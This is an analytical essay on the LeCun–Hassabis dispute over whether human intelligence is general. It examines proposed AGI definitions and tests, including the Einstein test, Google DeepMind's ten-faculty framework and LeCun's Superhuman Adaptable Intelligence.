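| System | Bits of settings | Most functions it could compute, out of about 2^(10^301,030) |
|---|---|---|
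| Human brain | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) |
| LLM with a trillion 16-bit parameters | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 2^(1.6 × 10¹³) |
| Thermostat with 32 settings | 5 | 32 |

We can express each system's share of all the functions as the number of times we would have to halve the total to reach that share. This number is 2^1,000,000, which has 301,030 digits, minus the system's bits of settings. Subtracting the brain's figure changes only about the last sixteen digits, and subtracting the thermostat's changes about one, so the three systems' shares are practically the same.

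The number of bits in a system's settings is not a good measure of its intelligence. The brain has 200 times as many as the LLM, but its 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits equal 400 terabytes, which twenty large hard drives can store without being intelligent.

Ranking systems by the share of possible functions on their own inputs that they can compute is worse still. The device with four switches can compute one in sixteen of its functions, a far larger share than a brain can. A device with a single input has only four possible functions (always yes, always no, copy the input, reverse it), so with two switches it could compute them all and would count as perfectly general.

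The count also gives every function equal weight, although almost all of them have no pattern. There are fewer than 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) descriptions shorter than 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 400 terabytes, so the count cannot rule out a brain that computes every function with a description that short. Nobody believes that brains can do this, but showing that they can't requires a better argument.

The rules of chess fit on a few pages, so the function that determines whether White can force a win from a given position has a short definition. People still cannot compute it reliably. Counting functions does not capture this limit on human intelligence, because the count does not measure how much work each function takes to compute.

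LeCun's calculation also does not contradict Hassabis's claim, which was about what a brain's architecture could learn with enough memory. The calculation fixes the memory at 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits.

### Whether "simple" only means simple to us

LeCun's reply to the objection about patternless functions is that what counts as simple depends on "our notion of what is simple", as he told Manyika. If he is right, it is circular to dismiss the functions people cannot handle as patternless, because they may have patterns that people cannot see.

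This point has some merit. A well-encrypted message looks like random digits to anyone without the key, though a short program could turn it back into ordinary text. Some of what people take for noise could also have structure they can't detect. The choice of a reference machine in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence raises a similar problem.

But the reply does not make LeCun's counting argument work. Every language has few short descriptions, so any other mind would also find almost all functions random and would be as specialized as people are. Two minds could easily disagree about whether an encrypted message is random, but they could disagree about most of the functions in LeCun's total only if the program that translates between their languages were unimaginably long.

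LeCun's own account of science also suggests that people can change what they find simple. Early astronomers needed complicated rules to predict why some planets seem to move backwards in the sky. Once astronomers pictured Earth as one of several planets orbiting the Sun, they would expect to see this backward motion when Earth overtakes another planet. LeCun tells this story to show why choosing a good representation matters, but it also shows people replacing an intuitive view of the sky with a better one.

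Goldfeder and colleagues replied to Hassabis that, in practice, people handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". This is true if "possible problems" means all possible functions, but it is equally true of any AI. The claim would be much more interesting if it meant a sliver of the problems worth solving, but their paper does not establish that.

The paper does offer some evidence, however. People make systematic errors of judgement and are poor at drawing conclusions from data with many variables. Nobody can tell what shape a protein will fold into by looking at its sequence, but AlphaFold can predict it. These are useful problems with plenty of pattern, so they support LeCun's argument much better than the count does.

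Nobody has a complete list of useful problems, so nobody can say what share of them people can solve. This also weakens Hassabis's description of brains as "extremely general".

### How much of the dispute is verbal

LeCun told Manyika that he disagrees with "the word general", and he called his dispute with Hassabis largely one of vocabulary. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to check whether a dispute is verbal. He begins with William James's example of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Everyone agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved, but whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means passing to the north of the squirrel, then the east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, then to one side, behind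 it and to its other side.

Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what an expression means, and partly verbal if they also disagree about something else. His test is to ban the expression and ask them to say what they still disagree about. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal. He allows an exception for words so basic that no other words can express what they mean, perhaps "good", but "general" is not one of them.

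*(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal bears a heavy burden of proof, because philosophers usually choose their words carefully. The burden is lighter for an exchange of posts on X, particularly when one of the two men has already called the dispute verbal himself.

When two sides define a word differently, Chalmers suggests replacing it with two new words. Here, "general₁" can mean able to handle every possible problem with limited resources, and "general₂" can mean general in principle, which is Hassabis's sense. Hassabis and LeCun agree that people are not general₁. Hassabis thinks that people are general₂, and Goldfeder and colleagues deny it, so the dispute is not only about words. But this remaining disagreement concerns a brain with unlimited time and memory, and it has little bearing on what either man builds.

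LeCun and Hassabis do not seem to disagree about what people can do. Both know that Carlsen loses to computers and that people designed the 747. They describe these facts differently because they compare people with different things. Chalmers gives a similar example, in which two speakers disagree about whether Michael Jordan is tall because one means tall for an academic and the other means for a basketball player. LeCun compares human abilities with every possible function, and almost anything looks narrow beside that. Hassabis compares brains with everything else we know of in the universe, and by that standard they look very broad.

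It would be natural to stop there. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, starts from the thought that once people find that a dispute is merely verbal, they should declare it over. But with the word "general" banned, at least three other disagreements remain:

- whether human abilities are the right reference point for an AI milestone
- what current AI systems lack
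- which methods will supply it

Strictly speaking, these disagreements are related to the original dispute but not part of it. Chalmers treats one disagreement as part of another only if settling the first would settle the second. Even if Hassabis persuaded LeCun that human abilities were the right reference point, LeCun could still say that humans are not general. Hassabis and LeCun argue about the word "general" partly because they disagree about these other matters.

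Goldfeder and colleagues see no reason to expect the most capable AI systems to have the same range of abilities as people, and they suspect that people treat themselves as the model of generality partly out of self-flattery. Hassabis, by contrast, defines AGI by human cognitive abilities. Whether those abilities are the right reference point depends on what the milestone is for. Someone forecasting when AI could take over an office job needs to compare it with people, but a biologist who wants to predict protein shapes does not.

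Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that the dispute matters even if it is verbal. They call semantics "extremely important" in defining the goal of a whole field, because believing that humans are general could lead researchers to settle for copying them. Chalmers agrees that words sometimes matter, as in laws and contracts. If a company signed an agreement that took effect when it reached AGI, its lawyers would have to decide what the term meant, however well everyone understood the technology.

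The risk of settling for copies of people seems smaller, because Hassabis believes human brains are general and his laboratory still built AlphaFold, which does a task no human can. AlphaFold is also the paper's leading example of a successful specialized system.

LeCun told Manyika that an intelligent machine needs to search for solutions and check them, which a pure LLM does not do. In some newer systems, an LLM produces many candidate answers and a second network picks the best, which he called "a very primitive form" of search. He also said that developers can never train an LLM on every question, so a system that seems very clever can suddenly give a foolish answer to an unfamiliar version of a basic question. Hassabis's January list of what current systems lack included more about memory and continual learning, but the two lists are compatible.

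LeCun and Hassabis disagree more sharply about methods. According to Fortune's January 2026 report from Davos, LeCun wants to train systems largely on video and have them predict events in terms of objects and concepts rather than individual pixels. Hassabis expects to build on existing systems.

The claim that humans are specialized gives no reason to prefer either world models or LLMs. A world model is also a finite system, so by LeCun's count it would cover the same negligible share of all functions as an LLM. Goldfeder and colleagues favour world models as a way to learn new tasks quickly, but they accept that their proposed goal does not require any particular architecture.

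## Hassabis's definition: every human cognitive ability

Hassabis's account of AGI has changed little. He described it at Davos in an interview that the journalist Alex Kantrowitz published as *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*. AGI, he said, means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, "and I mean all". He included the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. The system would have to produce a new theory in physics on the scale of general relativity and invent a new genre of art, as Picasso did. He also included physical intelligence, and gave elite athletes as his example.

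Hassabis still defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind when he shortened his forecast in October 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

Hassabis uses people as the standard because he sees the brain as the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. He added in a conversation with Manyika, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), that nobody will know for sure that they have built a fully general system until it matches everything the brain's architecture can do.

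This is a good reason to compare machines with brains, but a weaker reason to require every human cognitive ability. A machine could lack some of them and still be general, just as a general store doesn't have to sell everything. Hassabis's bar makes more sense as a precaution against announcing AGI too early than as a definition of "general".

Kantrowitz suggested that a system able to do all this would count as superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because individual people have done these things, and he reserved "superintelligence" for abilities beyond any human brain, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. But no individual has done all of these things, so a machine that met his definition would be far more capable than any person who has ever lived.

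### What he said was missing

In early 2026 Hassabis named six main abilities that AI systems lacked or had only in part:

- Learning from a few examples. A person can pick up a card game after watching a couple of hands.
- Continual learning. An LLM can look up a fact on the internet, but its parameters stay the same, so it does not retain the fact. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that nobody had yet cracked this problem, although DeepMind had made progress on it in games.
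- Long-term memory. Hassabis wanted systems to store only what is important, as he said the brain does, instead of keeping everything.
- Long-term planning. He gave the example of spending four years on a degree to get a better job ten years later.
- Consistency. The same system could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and get elementary maths wrong when someone worded the question differently.
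- Original conjectures. He told Manyika that it is much harder to come up with a conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis than to solve a difficult problem that somebody else has posed.

People do not fully meet the standard of consistency either. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people decide which cards to turn over to check a rule. Most get it wrong when the rule is about letters and numbers, but most get it right when the rule is about who is old enough to drink alcohol, although the logic is the same. Hassabis's comparison, though, was with a mathematician doing elementary maths, who would be much more reliable.

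Originality is an even higher standard, since very few people ever propose an important conjecture. It is also the hardest of the six to test, because recognizing a good conjecture may take decades.

### The Einstein test

Hassabis avoids this problem by using a discovery whose worth is already known. At the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) on 17 February 2026, he proposed training a system with a knowledge cutoff of "say 1911" and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. This is from the transcript in IISc's *Fireside Chat*, which misprints the theory's date as 1950 instead of 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, which covered an AI summit in New Delhi the same week, also gives 1911 and calls the proposal the "Einstein Test". In the conversation with Manyika, the cutoff is 1910.

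Some accounts describe a different test. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes one with a cutoff of 1901 that requires Einstein's results of 1905, including special relativity, E = mc² and his explanation of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The article dates this version to February, but at IISc Hassabis asked for general relativity.

The two versions would test different things. By the end of 1911, physicists had special relativity, and Hermann Minkowski had recast it as the geometry of four-dimensional spacetime. Einstein had also argued that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects and predicted that the Sun would bend starlight. A model with a 1911 cutoff would therefore start with much of Einstein's groundwork, though it would still have to work out that matter curves spacetime and find the equations that describe this curvature.

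A 1901 cutoff removes this groundwork, but it also removes evidence Einstein used, such as Philipp Lenard's important 1902 measurements of the photoelectric effect. A fair version of the 1905 test would have to include experiments published after 1901 but not the theories from those years.

Either test would be hard to run properly, mainly because later knowledge gets into the training text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe an LLM they trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. Some documents were misdated, and some old books had modern introductions or footnotes. The researchers built a filter to remove anachronisms, but the model still knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Such a leak would ruin the Einstein test, since a single modern footnote could reveal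 the idea of curved spacetime.

Old text is also harder to learn from. Levine and his co-authors found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts. The team also used Claude, a modern LLM, to judge the model's answers during conversational training, which gave the model some modern habits.

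They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of text from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text. If such a model failed to discover general relativity, it might be because the model was weak, and we would learn little about what the best LLMs could do.

Hassabis could reply that learning from little data is one of the abilities he wants to see, and that Einstein read far less than a trillion words. That is fair, but Einstein had also spent more than thirty years seeing and handling physical objects, which a model trained only on text has not done.

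Early attempts have mostly failed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. When Hla described the photoelectric effect to it, it once answered that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it did not develop the idea, and it usually imitated the language of old physics without understanding the phenomena.

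Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an accelerating lift, which was a step towards general relativity. Anyone who runs the test knows the answer and can give hints without meaning to. They can also ask the same question a thousand times and pick the one answer that looks right in hindsight. A convincing test would fix the prompts in advance and require the model to choose its best theory itself.

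A cheaper approach is to give a modern model the problem with the names hidden, but this does not work for relativity. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which an LLM with 20 billion parameters had to choose which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. The experiment used three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names, but only about half the time without them, which is no better than chance. The exception was Einstein's special relativity, where it scored 100% even without the names because it could recognise the algebra.

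*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests another option: giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws. Because the laws are new, the systems can't have picked them up from the history of physics. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues tried something similar with simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. Their model learned something, but it produced a different, incorrect law for each system. Artificial worlds are probably the better experiment, though success in one would be less impressive than rediscovering general relativity, because a designer has already decided which observations matter.

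Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks LLMs would fail the Einstein test for a deeper reason. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes between inferring a rule from many observations, deducing consequences from a rule, and proposing a new explanation. Einstein had to do the third, because he had too few observations to infer general relativity from data and nothing more basic from which to deduce its starting assumptions. Zahavy argues that a modern LLM could plausibly do the deductions if someone supplied the assumptions, but could not come up with them. His remedy, a world model that learns from more than text, is close to LeCun's. But he argues from a single historical case, which cannot establish that no LLM will ever come up with such assumptions.

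Even passing the test cleanly would be evidence of originality in only one field. Hassabis called it "a true test" of a full AGI system when he spoke at IISc, but in his conversation with Manyika he asked for several clear inventions, such as new physics or a game as elegant as Go, and exhaustive tests to find any gaps in the system's abilities.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind proposed such a set of tests in March 2026 in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues), which divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic, and the last two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. The table includes a hypothetical system's scores, expressed as percentiles of a human sample.

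| Faculty | What it covers | Invented system's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing images, sound and text | 99 |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer actions | 99 |
| Attention | Focusing on what is relevant | 99 |
| Learning | Acquiring new knowledge and skills | 30 |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | 99 |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | 99 |
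| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | 99 |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses and switching approach | 99 |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions to problems in particular fields | 99 |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding well | 99 |

The procedure has three stages:

1. Testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be "held out", meaning that developers keep them private so that no system can learn the answers in training. They should vary in format and difficulty, and an independent body should check them.
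2. A large sample of people do the same tasks with the same instructions and the same tools. The sample should represent the adult population, except that everyone in it has finished upper secondary school or the equivalent.
3. Testers combine the results into a score for each faculty and work out what percentage of the people the system beat. The ten percentages make up its cognitive profile.

In a sample of 1,000 people, the invented system would beat 990 on each of nine faculties and 300 on learning, giving it an average percentile of 92.1. But Burnell and colleagues do not average across faculties, and they say that a system below the median on even one has "significant cognitive weaknesses". A second system at the 55th percentile on every faculty would avoid that description, despite its much lower average.

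The weakness could matter a great deal in practice. A law firm might find the first system brilliant on its first day but slow to learn how the firm likes to work. Many firms would still prefer it to the second system, and could reasonably do so, because most of their work might depend on the other nine faculties. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to find out how much each faculty matters for real tasks.

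The median also should not be treated as the boundary of general intelligence. If people's scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would beat the median on all of them. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would beat the median on all ten, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. The other ten people would each have a "weakness" by this standard, even though the framework uses human intelligence as its model.

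Testers also have to decide which tools count as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a system with its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together. But a history test does not measure memory if the system can search the internet while taking it. Giving people the same tools makes the comparison fairer but does not solve this problem.

Google DeepMind published the framework without scores for any real systems. Burnell and colleagues said that good tests were scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. The shortage of good tests for learning is serious because Hassabis puts learning at the top of his list of missing abilities and told Kantrowitz that "general" means general learning.

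### The gap between the 99th percentile and Einstein

Matching a sample of ordinary adults is a much lower bar than Hassabis's. A thousand people chosen to represent the population will almost certainly not include anyone like Einstein or Mozart, and might not include many specialists either. Doctors make up less than 1% of adults in the United States, so a system could reach the 99th percentile on a test of medical knowledge and still know less than most doctors.

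Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They say that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample, but that the result would need further scrutiny because no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability. They considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample on every faculty, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

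The framework also has no separate score for creativity. Burnell and colleagues argue that people disagree about what makes a creative work good, especially when it is very new, so they test related abilities such as mental flexibility and knowledge instead. This is sensible for a standard test, but a system could get a perfect profile without producing the kind of original work that Hassabis requires.

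*Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, compared systems with a more demanding group, skilled adults. A "competent" system reached at least the 50th percentile of that group, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperformed everyone. On medical questions, the natural comparison would be with people trained in medicine. The paper rated narrow and general systems separately, so AlphaFold could be superhuman at its one task while the ChatGPT of 2023 was only "emerging", the lowest level of AGI.

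In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published *A Definition of AGI*, which requires AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They also used ten abilities, taken from a standard theory of human intelligence, and made each worth 10% of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories. Each ability is capped at 10%, so a system cannot make up for a poor memory by getting even better at mathematics. Burnell and colleagues cite this work among earlier efforts that, in their view, did not cover all of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people.

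### Whether people should set the target

LeCun objects that human abilities are too specialized to define a general target, and this objection applies to all these schemes. He and his co-authors also think such a target is too modest, since machines could be useful far beyond what people can do.

The ten-faculty framework is open to both complaints. A system that predicts protein shapes as well as AlphaFold would get little or no credit for it, because people cannot do the task. A percentile also does not distinguish a system slightly better than everyone in the sample from one a thousand times better. Burnell and colleagues accept that AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as sensing their surroundings with lasers, and say that later versions of the framework will need to account for them.

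But they have a good practical reason to start with people. Testers can recruit a thousand adults and measure what they can do, but nobody can draw a representative sample of all the problems worth solving. They also argue that a system with every human cognitive capability would be "a historic moment and a philosophical milestone". This seems right even if LeCun is correct that human intelligence is specialized. People built schools, professions and laws around what humans can do, so a machine that could do all of it would matter in a way that a machine with an equally wide but different set of abilities might not.

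The criticism that the target lacks ambition is much weaker against Hassabis, who wants one system to equal Einstein, Mozart and the best athletes. But nobody has a reliable way to measure whether a system has met his definition.

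## LeCun's replacement: speed of learning new tasks

In February 2026, LeCun and his co-authors proposed a target called Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which does not depend on anyone's intelligence being general. Before defining it, they argue that the existing definitions of AGI don't work.

### Doing and learning

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions along two axes. The first is whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them. A translator who already speaks Finnish can start a job today, while a gifted linguist who doesn't might need a year to learn it. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Together, the axes allow eight kinds of definition.

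OpenAI's charter, which refers to "economically valuable work", focuses on doing important human tasks. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, focuses on learning instead. ARC Prize, which runs contests based on those puzzles, quotes his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency".

Goldfeder and colleagues say that Legg and Hutter emphasize ability over adaptability, because their formula adds up the rewards an agent collects. This reading is doubtful because the formula also measures learning. An agent in an unfamiliar environment can collect much reward only by learning how the environment works.

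The paper leaves aside whether a truly intelligent system would need subjective experience, on the grounds that engineers have no way to test for it.

### Three criteria and seven verdicts

Goldfeder and colleagues then set three criteria for a useful definition:

- It must be feasible, meaning that a system could meet it in theory.
- It must be internally consistent. If it claims to be general, it must be general in a meaningful way.
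- It must be assessable, with a clear metric for progress.

They find that every definition in their table fails at least one criterion, and they list one failure for each.

| Definition | What it requires or measures | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible | Finite resources cannot give strong ability in all computable environments |
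| Morris and colleagues | A wide range of tasks at or above human level | Not feasible | Finite resources cannot give direct performance on so many tasks |
| Chollet | Efficiency in acquiring skills | Not consistent | Chollet himself calls human cognition general only "in a limited sense" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matching a well-educated adult | Not consistent | Human cognition is not general, and the target is too narrow |
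| Hassabis | Doing nearly any cognitive task that humans can | Not consistent | It covers only humans, and seems to leave out physical tasks |
| OpenAI's wording, under Morris and colleagues' name | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not consistent | It covers only tasks with economic worth |
| OpenAI's wording, under OpenAI's name | The same | Not assessable | Testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks |

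The last two rows contain the same sentence from OpenAI's charter. One row wrongly credits it to Morris and colleagues, probably because *Levels of AGI* quotes the charter when it reviews earlier definitions. The two verdicts are compatible, since a definition can fail in two ways, but listing the same definition twice makes the survey look larger than it is.

Four of the seven verdicts are "not consistent", and they depend almost entirely on the word "general". If Hendrycks and colleagues renamed their target "human-level AI", a term LeCun accepts, the inconsistency would disappear without any change to their tests. The complaint that their target is too narrow would still apply, but it concerns how ambitious the target is.

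The verdict on Hassabis also relies on a quotation from a 2024 article. In January 2026 he said AGI must include physical intelligence, so the objection about physical tasks no longer applies to him.

The two "not feasible" verdicts are weaker. Legg and Hutter proposed a scale, which can be feasible even if nobody can reach the top. Goldfeder and colleagues also mention a better objection, that nobody can compute the scores. Morris and colleagues require a wide range of tasks, not an infinite one, and humanity already handles such a range at human level with finite resources.

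The objection to OpenAI's wording is fairer, because the list of economically valuable tasks keeps changing. But testers could use a sample of tasks, just as a driving test covers only some roads.

### What SAI is

Goldfeder and colleagues define an SAI as "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It must also be able to adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. The measure of an SAI is how quickly it learns new skills and tasks.

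The definition does not require a system to be good at everything at once. On a literal reading, a system that learned chess and then forgot it while learning to lay bricks could still qualify, as long as it could learn chess again. Hassabis would not accept such a system as AGI, because he wants continual learning and long-term memory.

Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to Chollet's, except that they object to calling such an ability general and to using human intelligence as the benchmark. There is a further difference in what the two measures count. In simplified form, Chollet's formula gives a system this score for each task:

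generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

- Generalization difficulty is how far the final test goes beyond what the system met while learning.
- Priors are how much of the solution the system had before it started.
- Experience is how much relevant information it received while learning.

The formula then averages the scores across tasks, giving more weight to tasks that matter more. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) paraphrases it as the speed of learning divided by experience, knowledge and built-in structure. But Chollet's formula has no term for time, so a system that spends a week on three examples can score higher than one that processes three million examples in an hour.

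SAI's stated metric is the reverse, since it measures time and ignores how much the system already knew. At the end of their paper, Goldfeder and colleagues refer to "speed and efficiency" under realistic resource constraints, which is closer to Chollet's approach, but they don't explain how to combine the two.

Chollet counts priors and experience because, as ARC Prize warns, developers can use unlimited priors or training data to raise a system's skill, which hides how well it generalizes. Similarly, a student who has seen the exam paper may get full marks without being a quick learner.

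However, intelligence may involve more than learning efficiency. An experienced judge who has become slow to learn new things can still reason very well about a case. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the ordinary notion of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but accepts that efficient learning is one way intelligence shows itself.

### Two systems learning the same task

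How quickly a system appears to learn a task depends on whether we count its earlier training. In an invented example, two systems must learn to read a seventeenth-century clerk's handwriting with no more than one mistake per hundred words. System A has no earlier training, while System B has already trained on five million pages by other clerks.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to learn the clerk's handwriting | 2 | 8 |
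| Pages by this clerk that it needs | 10,000 | 200 |
| Pages in its earlier training | 0 | 5,000,000 |

A is four times as fast measured in hours, but B is fifty times as efficient measured in pages transcribed by the clerk. The difference would matter to an archive with only 300 transcribed pages, because A could never reach the required standard there.

If we include earlier training, A is again far ahead, with 10,000 pages against B's 5,000,200. But B can reuse its earlier training for other clerks. If each new clerk takes A another 10,000 pages and B another 200, A's total is still slightly lower after 510 clerks, but B's is lower from the 511th onwards. So even when we count all the training, the ranking depends on how many tasks the systems will have to learn.

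The number of hours also depends on money. If B's work divides evenly between computers, using eight instead of one would cut its time from eight hours to one, and B would overtake A without getting better at learning. Developers can therefore buy adaptation speed as well as skill, unless testers give every system the same hardware.

A system that could already read the clerk's handwriting would need no time to learn the task. It would then score well on the metric because of what it already knew, although Goldfeder and colleagues wanted to get away from lists of existing skills. LeCun has since made clear that he does not count existing knowledge as intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he wrote on LinkedIn in 2026 that real intelligence shows when someone solves new problems without prior training.

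Testers would therefore need tasks that are new to the system, so they would have to know what its developers trained it on or keep the tasks secret. Google DeepMind's ten-faculty framework has the same difficulty. Chollet's formula makes the problem explicit by including priors, but in practice nobody can measure precisely how much of a solution a large neural network already contains.

### The case for specialized systems

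Goldfeder and colleagues think an adaptive system should end up as a specialist. Their slogan, in effect, is that people should use one AI to fold proteins and a different one to fold laundry. Besides their argument about spreading finite energy over too many tasks, they draw on markets, where firms that perform too badly disappear. They expect buyers to pass over AI models that are too costly or unreliable for the job.

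They also point to "negative transfer", in which training on one task makes a model worse at another. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors, and two tasks can require opposite changes to the same parameter.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, *w*, and its error is (*w* − 1)² on one task and (*w* + 1)² on another. If developers train a separate model for each task, they can set *w* to 1 for the first and −1 for the second, and both errors are zero. If they train one model on both tasks, the best compromise is *w* = 0, with an error of 1 on each.

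However, a model with two parameters could use one for each task and reduce both errors to zero. If both tasks needed *w* = 1, training them together would do no harm, and examples of one could help the model learn the other. Whether tasks interfere therefore depends on the model's capacity and how much the tasks have in common.

Goldfeder and colleagues know that tasks can help each other. They add that some large models avoid interference between tasks by sending each input to a subset of their parameters, which they regard as specialization inside the model. This description is reasonable, but it makes their claim harder to refute. If one system predicted protein structures and folded laundry better than the specialized systems, they could say that it contained two specialists, even though its owner would have only one system.

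They also argue that planning is extremely hard in the worst case. In an arbitrary environment, the work needed to find a plan can grow much faster than the size of the problem. A specialist can avoid this by exploiting the structure of a restricted set of problems. This is a good argument against expecting one planner to handle every possible environment efficiently. It is weaker against a system for human tasks, because most of them are not worst cases, and people plan holidays and building projects without searching every possibility.

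AlphaFold is their best example. Google DeepMind designed its architecture and training for one scientific problem, predicting protein structures, and AlphaFold did this far more accurately than earlier methods. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods that make good use of more computing power tend to beat those built on human expertise. They expect that future developers of protein models will need to know less about proteins but will still benefit from training a system specifically on proteins.

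LeCun seems less committed to specialized systems when he talks about science. He told Manyika that the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized", and described a hope that future models would be more generic and make a wider range of predictions. For experiments that produce little data, he suggested training a generic model on many sources, then fine-tuning it (continuing its training) on data from the experiment.

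This is compatible with the paper, which also recommends learning generic knowledge before specializing. But it means the paper's slogan can apply only to the finished systems, because the AI that folds proteins and the AI that folds laundry could begin as copies of the same model.

### When general models match the specialists

Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI for robots, argued the opposite in October 2024. It said LLMs had replaced more specialized language systems because broad training made them better at the tasks those systems were built for, and it expected the same to happen with robots.

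By April 2026 there was some evidence that a single robot model could match specialists. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that performs a wide range of delicate tasks as well as models fine-tuned for each one. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, π0.7 matched the company's earlier specialists at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes.

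This result is some evidence against the view of Goldfeder and colleagues, who thought it "highly unlikely" that one AI for proteins and laundry would beat a laundry specialist, but it does not refute them. π0.7 only matched the specialists, and it was a newer model, so a specialist version of π0.7 might be better still. Espresso and laundry also have much more in common with each other than with proteins, since both involve moving objects with robot arms.

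The result about learning matters more for SAI. The Decoder reports that a two-armed industrial robot controlled by π0.7 folded T-shirts successfully 80% of the time, although the company had collected no folding data for that robot. What the model learned from other robots and tasks had carried over. So developers who want to maximize adaptation speed, as Goldfeder and colleagues recommend, would have a strong reason to train one model on many things.

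In one mathematics competition, a general model did better than specialist systems. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's specialist systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. A year later, a version of Gemini solved five of the six 2025 problems, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours.

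The two Olympiad papers contained different problems, and that version of Gemini was partly specialized, because the company had given it extra mathematical training and some hints about Olympiad problems. Still, a broad model with some specialist training worked better than the systems the company had built only for mathematics.

Natnael Getahun made a similar objection to the paper in a blog post, *Immediate Thoughts* (2026). Getahun agrees that human intelligence is specialized but thinks the comparison with animals and firms overlooks how easily AI can change. An animal is limited by the body it has, but developers can give a model more computing power or a new architecture. Getahun asks why an AI shouldn't fold both proteins and laundry "if it's cheap and really good at both tasks," and would rather reduce negative transfer than give up on general systems.

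Developers also have budgets, so they still face some trade-offs. But Getahun asks the right question, and the answer will vary. A laboratory that predicts millions of protein structures has good reason to use a small model that does nothing else. A household would probably prefer one robot that can do the laundry, wash up and make coffee, even if a laundry-only machine folded shirts slightly better.

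*Rethinking intelligence*, a post on Jeff Jarvis's blog BuzzMachine, calls the paper excellent and adds that specialization will help with safety by letting developers limit what a system can do, and therefore its power. That may be true of a model like AlphaFold, but not of SAI, which by definition can learn to outdo people at any human task, including dangerous ones.

### SAI under its own criteria

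Goldfeder and colleagues say SAI avoids the feasibility problem because it requires a system to adapt to tasks, not just do them. But the no-free-lunch theorem applies to learning too, so this change does not avoid it. SAI is more feasible than universal intelligence because it covers fewer tasks, only those that humans can do and others that are useful. The definitions of Hassabis and of Hendrycks and colleagues are limited in much the same way, so they should be feasible by the same standard.

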